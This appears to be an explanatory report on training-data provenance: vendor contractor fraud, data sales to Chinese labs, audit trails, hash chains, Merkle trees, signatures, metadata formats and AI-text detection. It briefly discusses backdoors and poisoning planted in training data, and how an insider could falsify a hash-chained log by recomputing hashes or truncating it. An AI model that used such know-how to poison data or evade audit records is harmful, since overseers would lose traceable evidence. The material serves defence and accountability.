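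Former employees told Forbes that the suspects were among the best programmers and worked up to 80 hours a week. One of the first suspects was a trusted project leader, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud-detection systems supported the suspicion. A former employee who reviewed video interviews saw several people wearing identical headsets behind one candidate, rather than the expected home office, and later saw the same room from another angle in a different candidate's interview. Staff worried that such workers could learn which kinds of data the laboratories value most.

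Mercor says that it now uses the identity-verification company Persona, has an anti-fraud team, and has some of the best detection systems in the industry. These are current defences, so they don't show whether the earlier suspicions were correct. Forbes' account relies on former employees and remains an allegation, but the method has worked elsewhere. *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an American judge sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for helping to place North Korean workers at more than 100 companies.

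Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026) describes how facilitators give these workers profiles with invented work histories and edited photographs. Each worker then uses a remote computer that appears to be in the right country, sometimes one owned by a paid collaborator. One computer can support several identities. Most of these workers aim to earn money for the state, but they may also steal proprietary information.

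Imperfect identity checks can still help. A security specialist told Fortune (2025) that even a little friction often sends such applicants to easier targets. But the same article describes software that can disguise a caller's voice and accent in real time, which makes a video interview weaker evidence of who someone is.

### Why a worker's identity is part of the data's provenance

Provenance records are meant to show who made an item. If a North Korean programmer works as "Dr Jones from Ohio", every record that credits Dr Jones with that work is false, even if nobody has altered the file since. Hashing the record would only preserve the error. If an investigator later finds a backdoor planted in one of the programmer's answers, the record will point to Dr Jones, who may be a victim of identity theft.

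She would also miss related items if the same person had worked under several names. Multiple identities undermine quality control too. Suppose a reviewer overlooks an error 20% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both miss it in

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$$

of cases. If both accounts belong to one person who judges the answer the same way each time, the figure is 20%, although the record still shows two approvals.

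The record can mislead even when contractors are who they say they are. Forbes reported that a Mercor manager on the Anthropic account recruited his father and brother as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in so-called bonuses. Mercor said it recovered the money and that the fraud cost customers nothing. A former employee alleged to Gazetteer SF, a local news outlet, that the father did most of a project that required doctoral-level computer science. If that is true, a client that wanted the judgement of many independent experts would have received mostly one man's, even if he was well qualified, and checking his passport wouldn't have revealed this. The record would need to show how much each person contributed and any connection with the manager who hired them.

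### American vendors and Chinese laboratories

A vendor can also pass on what it knows by selling to a client's competitors. In 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) attributes this estimate to two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. This second-hand figure covers labelling in general, not only the simulated workplaces used in reinforcement learning.

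Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) describes an October report in which the free-market advocacy group CASE used Forbes' figures to argue for targeted restrictions. CASE also objected that Surge AI, a vendor that works with the American military, reportedly supplies Tencent. The Pentagon calls Tencent a Chinese military company, a label Tencent disputes. In September, Lawfare published a more general argument for protecting expert training data.

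ChinaTalk's investigation followed on 11 November and named nine vendors with Chinese clients, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing. Its evidence varied between companies. For Mercor, ChinaTalk had seen data indicating sales of software-engineering environments to Alibaba. It warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could be dangerous, but didn't establish that any of the reported sales covered those subjects. Later that month, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cited two people with knowledge of the plan as saying that Mercor would open an office in Asia in 2027 to seek more clients there, including Chinese developers.

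RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), a Russian summary of a Forbes article, reports that founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor over its Chinese sales. Both companies compete with Mercor, so they could gain customers if American laboratories came to distrust it. Neither appears in ChinaTalk's list of nine, so restrictions might also hurt them less. The accusation could still be true, but their commercial interest is a reason to seek documentary evidence.

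Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese clients and denied helping them copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. He said they account for less than 1% of revenue. Forbes had earlier reported about 2% for the second quarter, which would be about $40 million a year based on Mercor's annualized revenue of $2 billion. The two figures may cover different periods.

The dispute depends mostly on what Mercor sold. If a vendor builds an imitation of PowerPoint at its own expense, it can sell the same product to an American and a Chinese laboratory without revealing either one's secrets. If OpenAI commissioned the product on exclusive terms, selling it again would be a leak. A less clear case is a vendor that might use what it learned on an American project to write new tasks for a Chinese client. Even an ordinary sale can save the buyer work. ChinaTalk says that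 Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work.

Figures from Mercor suggest how valuable a small collection of training data can be. In a September guide described by EconoTimes, the company said its specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks for training a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model. After training, the model solved 27.29% of 480 separate test tasks at the first attempt, up from 16.11%, an increase from about 77 tasks to 131. The guide doesn't say that Alibaba bought anything. Because Mercor sells such tasks, outsiders have reason to repeat the test.

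Lawfare adds that vendors now use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts, so a Chinese buyer might receive the output of American models even if the vendor never reused a client's file. To settle an accusation like the one against Mercor, an auditor would need the lineage of each task, including who paid for it, which earlier tasks its writers adapted and which models they used.

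### Which controls address which exposure?

Different safeguards protect against impostors, malicious software and a vendor's conflicts of interest. Least-privilege access means giving each person or program only the files needed for the current job.

| Control | What it limits | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Impostors who apply for contractor accounts | Verified workers who copy files; malicious software |
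| Least-privilege access | How much one account or program can read | Misuse of files that the job requires |
| Separation of clients' projects | One client's data or methods reaching another | Know-how that staff carry in their heads |
| Access logs | Copying that would otherwise go unnoticed | The first theft; photographs of a screen |
| Deletion at the end of a contract | Later theft of old projects | Copies that someone made earlier |

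Better identity checks on contractors wouldn't have stopped the malicious code in LiteLLM, but least-privilege access could have limited the damage, depending on what the tool needed to read. If a vendor has 50 projects and each employee can open only two, one stolen password exposes two projects instead of all 50. Someone has to update the permissions whenever people change projects, which is inconvenient, and a fast-growing company may put it off.

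A vendor can go further by separating its clients, giving each one its own storage, encryption keys and, ideally, staff. This is the most relevant control for a vendor that serves competing laboratories. The main remaining risk is managers who oversee several projects, because they know what each client wants. A laboratory could ask the vendor not to move a manager directly to a competitor's project, although this would make it harder for the vendor to assign its best people.

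Logs help only if someone reads them. A reviewer can easily spot a contractor who normally opens 40 tasks a day and opens 4,000 one night, but one who copies ten extra tasks a day looks like a diligent worker. The monitored accounts must also have no access to the logs, or an intruder using one could erase the evidence.

Deleting old projects reduces how much can be stolen. A vendor that finishes ten projects a month and keeps each for three years holds about 360 old projects at any time, compared with 30 if it deletes them after three months. But a vendor that hopes to resell its work has a financial reason to keep it, and the client can't easily verify that no copy remains. Contracts therefore need to cover backups and subcontractors, and the vendor should record what it deleted and when.

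### Provenance records can identify contributors

The more fully a record describes who made an item, the more harm it can do if it leaks. A vendor may collect passports, face scans and recordings to verify its workers, and thieves want these kinds of files. According to Kommersant, one of the lawsuits against Mercor alleges that the company collected contractors' interviews, biometric data and computer-monitoring data, and shared these with its partners. Checking identity throughout a contract would catch people who hand their accounts to somebody else, but it would also require more of this surveillance.

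Removing names may not protect contributors. Suppose a vendor has 30,000 contractors and the record of a bee-disease question lists the author's profession, location and working day. If one contractor in 300 is a vet, one in 20 lives in Wales and one in five worked that Sunday, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of matches is

$$30{,}000 \times \frac{1}{300} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{5} = 1$$

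A colleague could probably identify a contributor. This could discourage contributors from difficult but useful work, such as writing examples of abuse to teach a model to recognise it.

Replacing an identity number with its hash is also weak protection. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all within seconds to find a match. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as nobody else obtains the key.

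It is safer to put a random contributor number in the dataset and store the list that links numbers to people separately, under the control of different staff. A reviewer could then find everything by contributor 4,817 without learning her name. If the reviewer found evidence of poisoning, a named official could approve looking up that one person in the list, and the system would log the request. An outside identity service could also confirm that two numbers belong to different people without revealing who they are.

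This protects contributors better than a single open record, but the outside service becomes another place from which documents can leak, and the list has to be kept for as long as anyone might need to investigate the model. If the vendor deletes the list when the contract ends, it protects its former workers' privacy but can never again identify who wrote the data.

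## How does provenance metadata become an audit trail?

An investigator may want other records besides a list of contributors, and people who handle training data have to decide what to record before they know what anyone will ask. Several groups have published formats for such records, but most help developers choose or load a dataset, which takes less information than an investigation does.

### What do current formats record?

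In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its limits. A dataset's makers answer more than 50 questions in prose, such as why the dataset exists, how they collected and cleaned it, and whether they kept the raw data. Gebru and colleagues didn't want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped that writing them would make people think about their choices. But investigators can't reliably use a program to search these prose answers or connect them to a particular file.

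The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its provenance standards for firms that exchange data. Bobbit, an engineer at Cisco, co-chairs the committee developing the specification at OASIS, a standards body. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, she lists eight areas the standards cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. The basic fields include a unique identifier, the issuer, the dates of creation and issue, and the places where the data are processed and stored. A buyer can compare two vendors' datasets field by field. Bobbit advises companies to start with their riskiest and most valuable datasets, since few could document everything at once.

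Croissant is a file format from the engineering consortium MLCommons that both people and programs can read. A Croissant file gives the dataset's name, creator, licence and publication date, lists the dataset's files with their hashes, and describes their columns so that a training program can load them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face generate Croissant files automatically, which has spread the format widely. However, the software copies whatever licence the uploader entered, including any mistakes.

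The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for Content Credentials, signed records attached to photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to datasets and models. A credential contains a file's hash and the issuer's signature, and can list other files as "ingredients". An image dataset's credential can list every image, and each image can have its own credential. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the training and test portions of a dataset, because an attacker could tamper with the data or with how they are divided or ordered.

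Text datasets can't hold a credential inside the file, so the publisher has to store it in a separate "sidecar" file, which is easy to lose. One example in the guidance also illustrates the risk of filling in such records by hand. It gives the same hash for a model's structure, its parameters and its training data. This is presumably a placeholder, but if a real record repeated the hash this way, a program checking it would report that at least two of the files were wrong.

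| Format | What it describes | Who fills it in | Version and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | A whole dataset, in prose | The dataset's makers | First version 2018, revised 2021; a questionnaire with no file format |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | A whole dataset, in fixed fields | The organisation that issues the data | Now in development at OASIS |
| Croissant | A dataset, its files and their columns | Uploaders and hosting sites | Version 1.0 in 2024; Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support it |
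| C2PA credentials | A dataset, part of one, or a single file | Whoever signs the credential | Guidance for version 2.2; its sample dataset has three videos |

None of these formats requires a curator to name the person who approved a filter setting or to give a reason for each document left out. An organisation that wants an audit trail has to add that information and link it to the rest of the metadata.

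### One hospital note out of a million

Imagine that Northmoor, an invented hospital, wants a model that summarises patients' notes. Its data team exports 1,240,000 notes and trains the model on 1,000,000 of them. The record for one note, which a heart specialist dictated after an appointment, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | note-0481726, version 3 | To find the same note in every later record |
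| Source | Outpatient system, export of 2 February 2026 | To look up the original |
| Creator | Staff member 2093 | To find other notes by the same writer |
| Creator type | Person using a machine (dictation software) | To find notes with similar errors |
| Creation time | 14 May 2024, 10:42 | To find notes from the same period |
| Last edited | 16 May 2024 | To see that someone corrected the note |
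| Permission | Access committee decision 88 | To check whether the team could use it |
| Processing | Name-removal program, version 2.4 | To find notes with the same processing |
| Hash | SHA-256, beginning 7c1e90ab | To check that the text hasn't changed |

The creator and time entries are only as reliable as the people and systems that supplied them. The identifier has to be stable, meaning the hospital never reuses it for another note and any correction creates a new version. If the specialist edits the note again in March, the record must still point to version 3, because the model learned from that version.

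This record shows where the note came from but not how it got into the model. The data team first ran a filter that removed 150,000 duplicates, 62,000 notes with fewer than 20 words and 28,000 notes from patients who had opted out. The notes that remained became version 3 of the dataset. Each later step refers to the one before it:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Responsible | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
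| 2 February | Export | Export program, run by engineer 12 | 1,240,000 notes, under committee decision 88 |
| 9 February | Change to filter | Engineer 12; manager 4 approves | Minimum length rises from 10 words to 20, because "short notes contain little information" |
| 10 February | Filtering | Filter program, version 5.1 | Rejects 240,000 notes and saves a reason for each |
| 11 February | Dataset registered | Engineer 12 | Dataset version 3, with a hash for the full list of notes |
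| 3 March | Training starts | Engineer 15 | Run 17, with dataset version 3, the base model, the code version and the settings |
| 9 March | Model saved | Training program | Model 17, with its hash |
| 20 March | Approval | Clinical safety lead | Use on two heart wards for three months |
| 1 April | Release | Release program | Model 17 goes live on those wards |

In June, a pharmacist discovers that note-0481726 gives ten times the correct dose of a drug. The safety team can follow the links forward from the note to dataset version 3, run 17 and model 17, and then to any other dataset or model that used the note. Without these links, the team would know that the note was wrong but not which models to test. The same problem arose with image generators in 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B. Nobody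 could list all the image generators derived from that dataset, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026).

The records of excluded notes are just as useful. Suppose nurses complain that the model never mentions missed appointments. A reviewer looks through the 62,000 short notes that the filter removed and finds that thousands of them say only "Did not attend". She can then look up the change of 9 February, who was responsible and why they made it. The engineer honestly but wrongly believed that short notes contain little information, and the reviewer can correct the mistake by lowering the threshold.

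A hospital needs little storage to log rejections. At 100 bytes each, 240,000 rejections take up 24 megabytes. The Olmo pipeline, which rejected almost 250 billion web documents, would have needed about 25 terabytes. A web-scale curator might instead save the filter program, its settings and the original archive files, so that someone could rerun the filter and recover the reason for each rejection.

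### Which events should an audit trail contain?

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) set out a general design for such logs. They argue that datasheets describe a dataset or model at only one moment, and that developers' usual tracking software records settings and test results but often not who approved a change. Their design combines the technical and human records in one sequence and has three layers: capture, store and use.

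In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing tools write an entry whenever something happens. Typical events are the registration of a dataset, the start of fine-tuning, an evaluation, a saved copy of the model, a release, a change of settings and an incident. Software can't record a human decision so easily, so people enter three further kinds of event themselves:

- An approval, such as the safety lead's permission to use model 17 on two wards.
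- A risk waiver, which allows a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. The hospital might let the team train before a second privacy check has finished, provided that nobody releases the model.
- An attestation, in which someone vouches for a fact, such as that the team had the right to use every note.

Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives a reason, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

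All events share a short list of fields, including an identifier, a time, the system and actor involved, the event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and release. Because the fields are standard, a program can enforce rules about them. For example, it could reject the 1 April release unless it found an approval covering those two wards.

The store layer keeps the events in order and makes tampering detectable. In the use layer, a reviewer can check the log for signs of tampering, pull out everything about one model, and compare two versions. Her access can also be logged as an event, so the hospital knows who has read the evidence.

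The standard fields track data only at the dataset level. To trace a single note, the hospital also needs the list of note records, and the event that registers dataset version 3 must contain a hash of that list. The team must also pass the dataset's identifier to the training logger. Ojewale and colleagues' shortest code example passes only a model identifier, so a team that copied it without adding the dataset's identifier would have no recorded link between the notes and the model.

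Different organisations often hold different parts of the history. Northmoor may have bought its base model from a company that won't show its logs to customers. Under the proposed design, the company can publish a signed reference to a log entry and a few harmless details, such as the model's version and hash. Northmoor puts the reference in its own log, and an auditor with access to both logs can later check that the reference matches the entry.

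Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that their design works with common training software. They didn't test it in a working organisation, and they say researchers still need to find out how auditors would use such logs and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour. The program is good evidence that developers can add an audit trail without rebuilding their systems, but not that the trail would prevent harm or that busy managers would record their reasons honestly.

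### Hash chains

If the engineer who changed the filter can also edit the log, he could replace his mistaken reason with a better one. A hash chain makes this detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here e_i is the i-th event, h_{i−1} is the hash stored with the previous event, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the program joins the two pieces of data before hashing. The first event has no event before it, so Ojewale and colleagues' program uses the word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash.

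The change to the filter is the second event in Northmoor's log. If the engineer edits that entry, its hash no longer matches the stored value h₂. If he also replaces h₂, the third event no longer matches h₃, because the original h₂ was used to compute h₃. A reviewer who recalculates the chain from the start will find the first mismatch.

The engineer can get around this by recalculating every hash after his edit, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for a log of this size. He could also delete the last few events, since the remaining chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain shows that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this is true only if the reviewer knows what the latest hash should be.

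The hospital therefore has to deposit its latest hash where the engineer can't change it, such as with a regulator or a public timestamping service. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping as a way to strengthen the store. If Northmoor deposits a hash every night, an insider can secretly rewrite only the current day's events. The hash of the whole log is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the patients to the regulator.

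### Merkle trees

A hash chain suits a log, which people read in order. It is less convenient for a dataset, because an auditor would have to process all the notes to check only note-0481726. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one note without seeing the others.

The method is easiest to follow with four notes, A, B, C and D. The hospital hashes each note's record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Finally, it joins and hashes the two results:

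$$h_{AB} = H(h_A \,\|\, h_B), \qquad h_{CD} = H(h_C \,\|\, h_D), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{AB} \,\|\, h_{CD})$$

The last hash is the root. Changing any part of any record, including its creator or time, changes the root. The hospital includes the root in the dataset's registration event and deposits that event outside the hospital with the rest of the log.

To prove that C is in the dataset, the hospital gives a reviewer C's record and two hashes, h_D and h_AB. Without needing to see A, B or D, she calculates h_C from the record, combines it with h_D to get h_CD, and combines that with h_AB. If the result matches the deposited root, C was in the list when the hospital made the deposit.

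Each step up the tree halves the number of hashes, so four notes take two steps. For a million notes, the number of steps is

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20$$

The reviewer needs one hash for each of the 20 steps, and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A list of all the notes' hashes would take 32 megabytes. The proof grows slowly as the dataset gets larger, and for the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mixture, it would need 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

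Hospital notes need extra protection because a proof contains hashes of other patients' records. As with hashed Social Security numbers, someone could guess what a record contains and check the guess against its hash. The hospital can prevent this by adding a different long random number to each record before hashing it, and revealing that number only to a person who has the right to check that record.

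One of the 28,000 patients who opted out may want the opposite proof, that the hospital didn't use her note. An ordinary Merkle tree can't provide this, but a tree built from notes sorted by identifier can. If her note is number 0500311, the hospital can prove that notes 0500310 and 0500312 are next to each other, which leaves no place for hers. An auditor has to check once that the whole list is in order. The proof covers only that identifier, so a copy of her note under another number could still be in the dataset.

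### Why can't someone write the history later?

If Northmoor waits until somebody asks a question before reconstructing what happened, the data may have changed. Doctors correct notes, and the hospital deletes old files when their retention period ends, so an export in June won't match February's. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that outside sources can also change without notice. A vendor may change how it cleans its data, or a crawler's operator may change its rule for removing duplicates, and the buyer won't find out unless it records the state of the source when it collects the data. Even a setting for how often a program retries a failed download can change what ends up in the dataset.

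Retraining usually won't recover the history either. Suppose the hospital loses its log and doesn't know whether it trained model 17 on dataset version 3 or version 4. It could train a new model on each version and compare their hashes with model 17's, but training rarely produces exactly the same model twice. Neither hash would be likely to match, so a mismatch wouldn't rule out either dataset. For the same reason, Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a model's hash can't be used to check whether its developer followed the documented procedure.

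Gensyn's replayable training is an exception to this general claim about AI systems. It helps only developers who used such software from the start and kept their data, and it can't make a finished run repeatable.

Reasons are even harder to recover than data. By June, the engineer may honestly remember that he raised the length limit to protect privacy, although the reason he recorded on 9 February was that short notes contain little information. *Fine-Tuning Dataset Provenance* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes what happens in practice when a regulator asks, six months after a release, which training examples came from users who have since withdrawn consent. The developers search through old emails and a description file that nobody has updated.

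Someone will occasionally forget to log an event, so the log should have two time fields, one for when the event happened and one for when somebody recorded it. If the hospital adds a missing approval in June and dates it honestly, a reviewer can see that it was written from memory. If it had only the date 20 March, it would look as though the safety lead had written it before the release.

### How good are existing records?

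The best-known evidence comes from the Data Provenance Initiative. In a 2023 audit, published in a journal the following year, its researchers examined 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing more than 1,800 datasets. They compared the licence labels on hosting sites with the terms set by the datasets' creators. The sites gave no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the labels were wrong. The correct licence was often stricter than the label, so a company that trusted the site could have used data commercially without permission.

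The researchers searched papers, websites and code repositories, and reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%. People can therefore sometimes repair poor provenance, but a licence is unusually easy to recover because its author has normally published it somewhere. Data teams are much less likely to have published their reasons for rejecting a document.

These figures are now history, and hosting sites may have improved since. But the developers of a provenance project still cited the 70% figure in November 2026, and newer reports describe similar problems with models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and that people can falsify the documentation on such sites or remove metadata. A model whose page describes it as trained from scratch may be an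 altered copy of another one. (Cisco's toolkit looks for such copies by examining the models themselves.)

Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems depends on 11,508 software packages. A change to a package that splits text or removes duplicates could alter a dataset even if the team's own code stayed the same. So besides recording "version 5.1" of the filter program, the hospital should save the automatically generated list of packages that the program used.

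### Apache Sourcelume and OpenWALDO

Two open-source projects from 2026 are meant to make complete records more common. One, Apache Sourcelume, became a full project in August at the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) describes Sourcelume as a way to sign and publish metadata in existing formats, without adding another vocabulary for describing datasets.

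*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes an audit trail made of two kinds of record. Dataset producers publish one kind, which covers a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. Model producers publish the other, which refers to the dataset records by identifier and gives the number and share of tokens from each dataset. A registry stores both so that anyone can look them up. The model's producer must also mark its disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. If a laboratory lists datasets that account for 50%, 30% and 15% of its model's training tokens and marks the record "partial", a reader knows that 5% is missing.

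So far the examples are modest. The developers tested the dataset record on the Danish Foundation Models project's DFM Mímir corpus, checking its component datasets against tables in the corpus's own report. This showed that the format could hold the information, but not that the report was right. They are demonstrating the model record with a model they call tiny. A small model is a sensible way to test a new format, but it avoids the hardest parts of documenting a commercial model, which may involve thousands of sources, confidential contracts and several data teams.

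Nierbeck and Goodyear argue that a published record at a fixed address at least lets other people check whether a producer is telling the truth. They don't claim that Sourcelume does this checking itself. A false statement about a named dataset is easier to disprove than a vague paragraph in a technical report. But the laboratories with the most to hide can choose "undisclosed" or publish nothing.

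OpenWALDO is trying to build a shared training corpus with provenance records from the beginning. According to GlobeNewswire's *Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer builds OpenWALDO* (2026), a press release, these records will connect sources and licences to selections of data, training runs and released models. A correction to one source would then help everyone who uses the corpus. A company could add its own private data, but the public records would not cover it. The press release describes a plan, and the project's value will depend on whether anyone trains a useful model on the corpus.

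### What do the security agencies recommend?

In May 2025 the American National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or run AI systems. The agencies recommend using reliable sources, recording where data came from and how they moved through the system, and keeping changes in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The aim is to prevent any single person or organisation from manipulating the data unnoticed. The agencies also recommend comparing hashes when storing and transferring data.

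The agencies emphasise digital signatures. To sign a dataset, its publisher uses a secret key to calculate a value from the data's hash. Anyone can check the value with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. The agencies say the original dataset should have a signature, and whoever later revises it should sign the revision. They suggest using trusted certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for who owns a key) and signature methods that future quantum computers couldn't break.

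At Northmoor, the engineer who removed the short notes would have to sign dataset version 3 with his own key, because a shared "data team" key would leave six people under suspicion after an incident. However, a thief who stole his laptop might be able to sign as him. The hospital would need to store the keys securely, cancel a key as soon as someone reports it missing, and record which keys were valid on which dates.

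A person can sign every revision at a hospital that makes a few dozen changes a year. A web pipeline changes billions of documents automatically, and nobody can meaningfully approve each one, so a person should sign the program and its settings, and the program should sign its output with a separate key. A reviewer can then tell which decisions people made and which they left to software.

### What can't a signature show?

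A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed particular data and the data haven't changed since. C2PA says credentials can help prevent poisoning, which is true if an attacker alters a dataset after its publisher signs it. Like plain hashes, credentials don't help if the data were already bad when signed, so Northmoor's signature on version 3 also covers the tenfold dosing error.

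A signature identifies the signer only if the key is linked to the right person. A contractor working under a stolen name can still produce a valid signature. The signature also doesn't prove when he signed, because he can set his computer's clock to any date. A trusted timestamping service can show that the data existed by a certain time, but the data may be much older.

C2PA suggests that consumers could use signed training and test sets to prove that a developer hadn't chosen its examples selectively. A consumer with access to both sets can compare them statistically and use the signatures to check that she has the right files. But a developer could try 20 ways of dividing the data and sign only the one with the best test result. To detect this, the consumer would need a log that included the other 19.

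Omissions are the hardest problem, because every signature in an incomplete record can be valid. Northmoor's engineers might train model 17 on version 3 plus 10,000 notes bought from a vendor and never registered. The Merkle proof for note-0481726 would still work, the hash chain would still match the deposited value, and the safety lead's approval would be genuine. The hospital can make this harder by having the training program hash every file it opens and by giving it access only to registered datasets. An engineer who controls that program could still bypass both measures, and an auditor who suspected this would need evidence from outside the log, such as the vendor's invoice or the model's behaviour.

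## What do creator type and creation time reveal?

The record for note-0481726 at Northmoor, the invented hospital, lists the note's creator type as a person using dictation software and its creation time as 14 May 2024. How well these fields help someone find related notes depends on how the hospital defined them and who filled them in.

### Categories of creator

The best-known list of creator types is *Digital Source Type*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news media. The list began as a way to distinguish digital photographs from scanned film and now includes several categories for generative AI. IPTC intended it mainly for images and video, but most categories have an equivalent in text.

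| IPTC category | What it covers | A comparable text |
|---|---|---|
| Digital creation | Work by a person using non-generative tools | A beekeeper types an article |
| Edited using generative AI | Corrections or additions by a generative model | A chatbot polishes her article |
| Created using generative AI | Output of a model trained on captured content | A chatbot writes the article from a one-line request |
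| Composite including generative AI elements | Several parts, at least one of them generated | Her article, followed by a chatbot's summary |
| Data-driven media | Data presented through human programming | A program puts hive temperatures into a fixed sentence |

IPTC's list of terms changes over time. IPTC retired "created by software" in 2022 in favour of more specific terms, and in 2024 it replaced "digital art" with "digital creation". An investigator who finds the code for "created by software" in an old record can't tell whether a program drew the picture from a formula or turned somebody's data into a chart. Whoever creates a record should therefore note which version of the list they used.

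Categories can also overlap. *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, a page of the web vocabulary Schema.org, offers the same codes to website owners without declaring them mutually exclusive. A curator counting human-made and machine-made items must decide how to count an item that has two codes.

### Who wrote it when a person and a model both did?

A single label works badly for text that a person planned and a model wrote. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, separated a document's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from its prose. Each can come from a person or a model, which gives four cases. The researchers asked 72 language models to judge the source of each. The table shows how often Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, was right on a sample of 860 documents.

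| Case | Correct about the prose | Correct about the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | 100% | 100% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 100% | 98% |
| AI ideas, AI prose | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 81.2% | 99.3% |

The last case is difficult partly because definitions of it differ. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, including a set of documents in which the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. The commercial detector Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. The same lightly edited article could therefore be "AI" in one dataset and "human" in another without anyone making a mistake. Separate fields for ideas and prose would record more than a single field, but writers would have to remember how they worked.

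### Declared labels and guessed labels

A creator type can be a declaration by someone who knows how the item was made, or a detector's estimate based only on the text. Declarations can be false. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites evidence of machine-written text in annotations that researchers bought from crowdworkers as human work, and the workers had an obvious reason not to disclose it.

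Detectors now rarely flag human writing as machine-written, at least on standard tests, but some miss much of the text that machines write. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite abstracts that a scientific journal had published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then expanded these into a new abstract. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026.

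Suppose a curator has a million abstracts, 100,000 of them rewritten by a model, and keeps only those that the detector labels human. With Muse-Glimmer's miss rate, 79,800 rewrites would remain among about 899,820 human abstracts, so the machine share would be

$$\frac{79{,}800}{79{,}800 + 899{,}820} \approx 8.1\%$$

The detector would have reduced the share only from 10%. With GPT-5's miss rate, the share would fall to about 0.7%. The curator can't calculate this without knowing which models wrote the text, and she often doesn't know.

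Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. One trained on text from Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although detectors of this kind had caught over 99% of the previous model's rewrites. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged about one in eight human abstracts. Companies' advertised figures don't necessarily contradict these results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy, but that was for text a model had generated, which is easier to detect than a human abstract a model has rewritten.

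Error rates also depend on how uncertain verdicts are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false accusations when only an "AI" verdict counted. The false positive rate of one detector, GPTZero, rose tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts also counted. A useful record would therefore include the detector's name, version, verdict and score, so that someone can repeat the check when a better detector appears. It should never present the detector's guess as the writer's own declaration.

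### Which rules now supply labels?

The European Union's AI Act is starting to make declarations automatic. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that binding duties would begin on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI systems must mark their audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as generated or altered. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) noted that a proposed amendment would give systems already on the market until 2 December. On that day, BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that marking had become compulsory. China has required labels in the metadata of generated files since September 2025.

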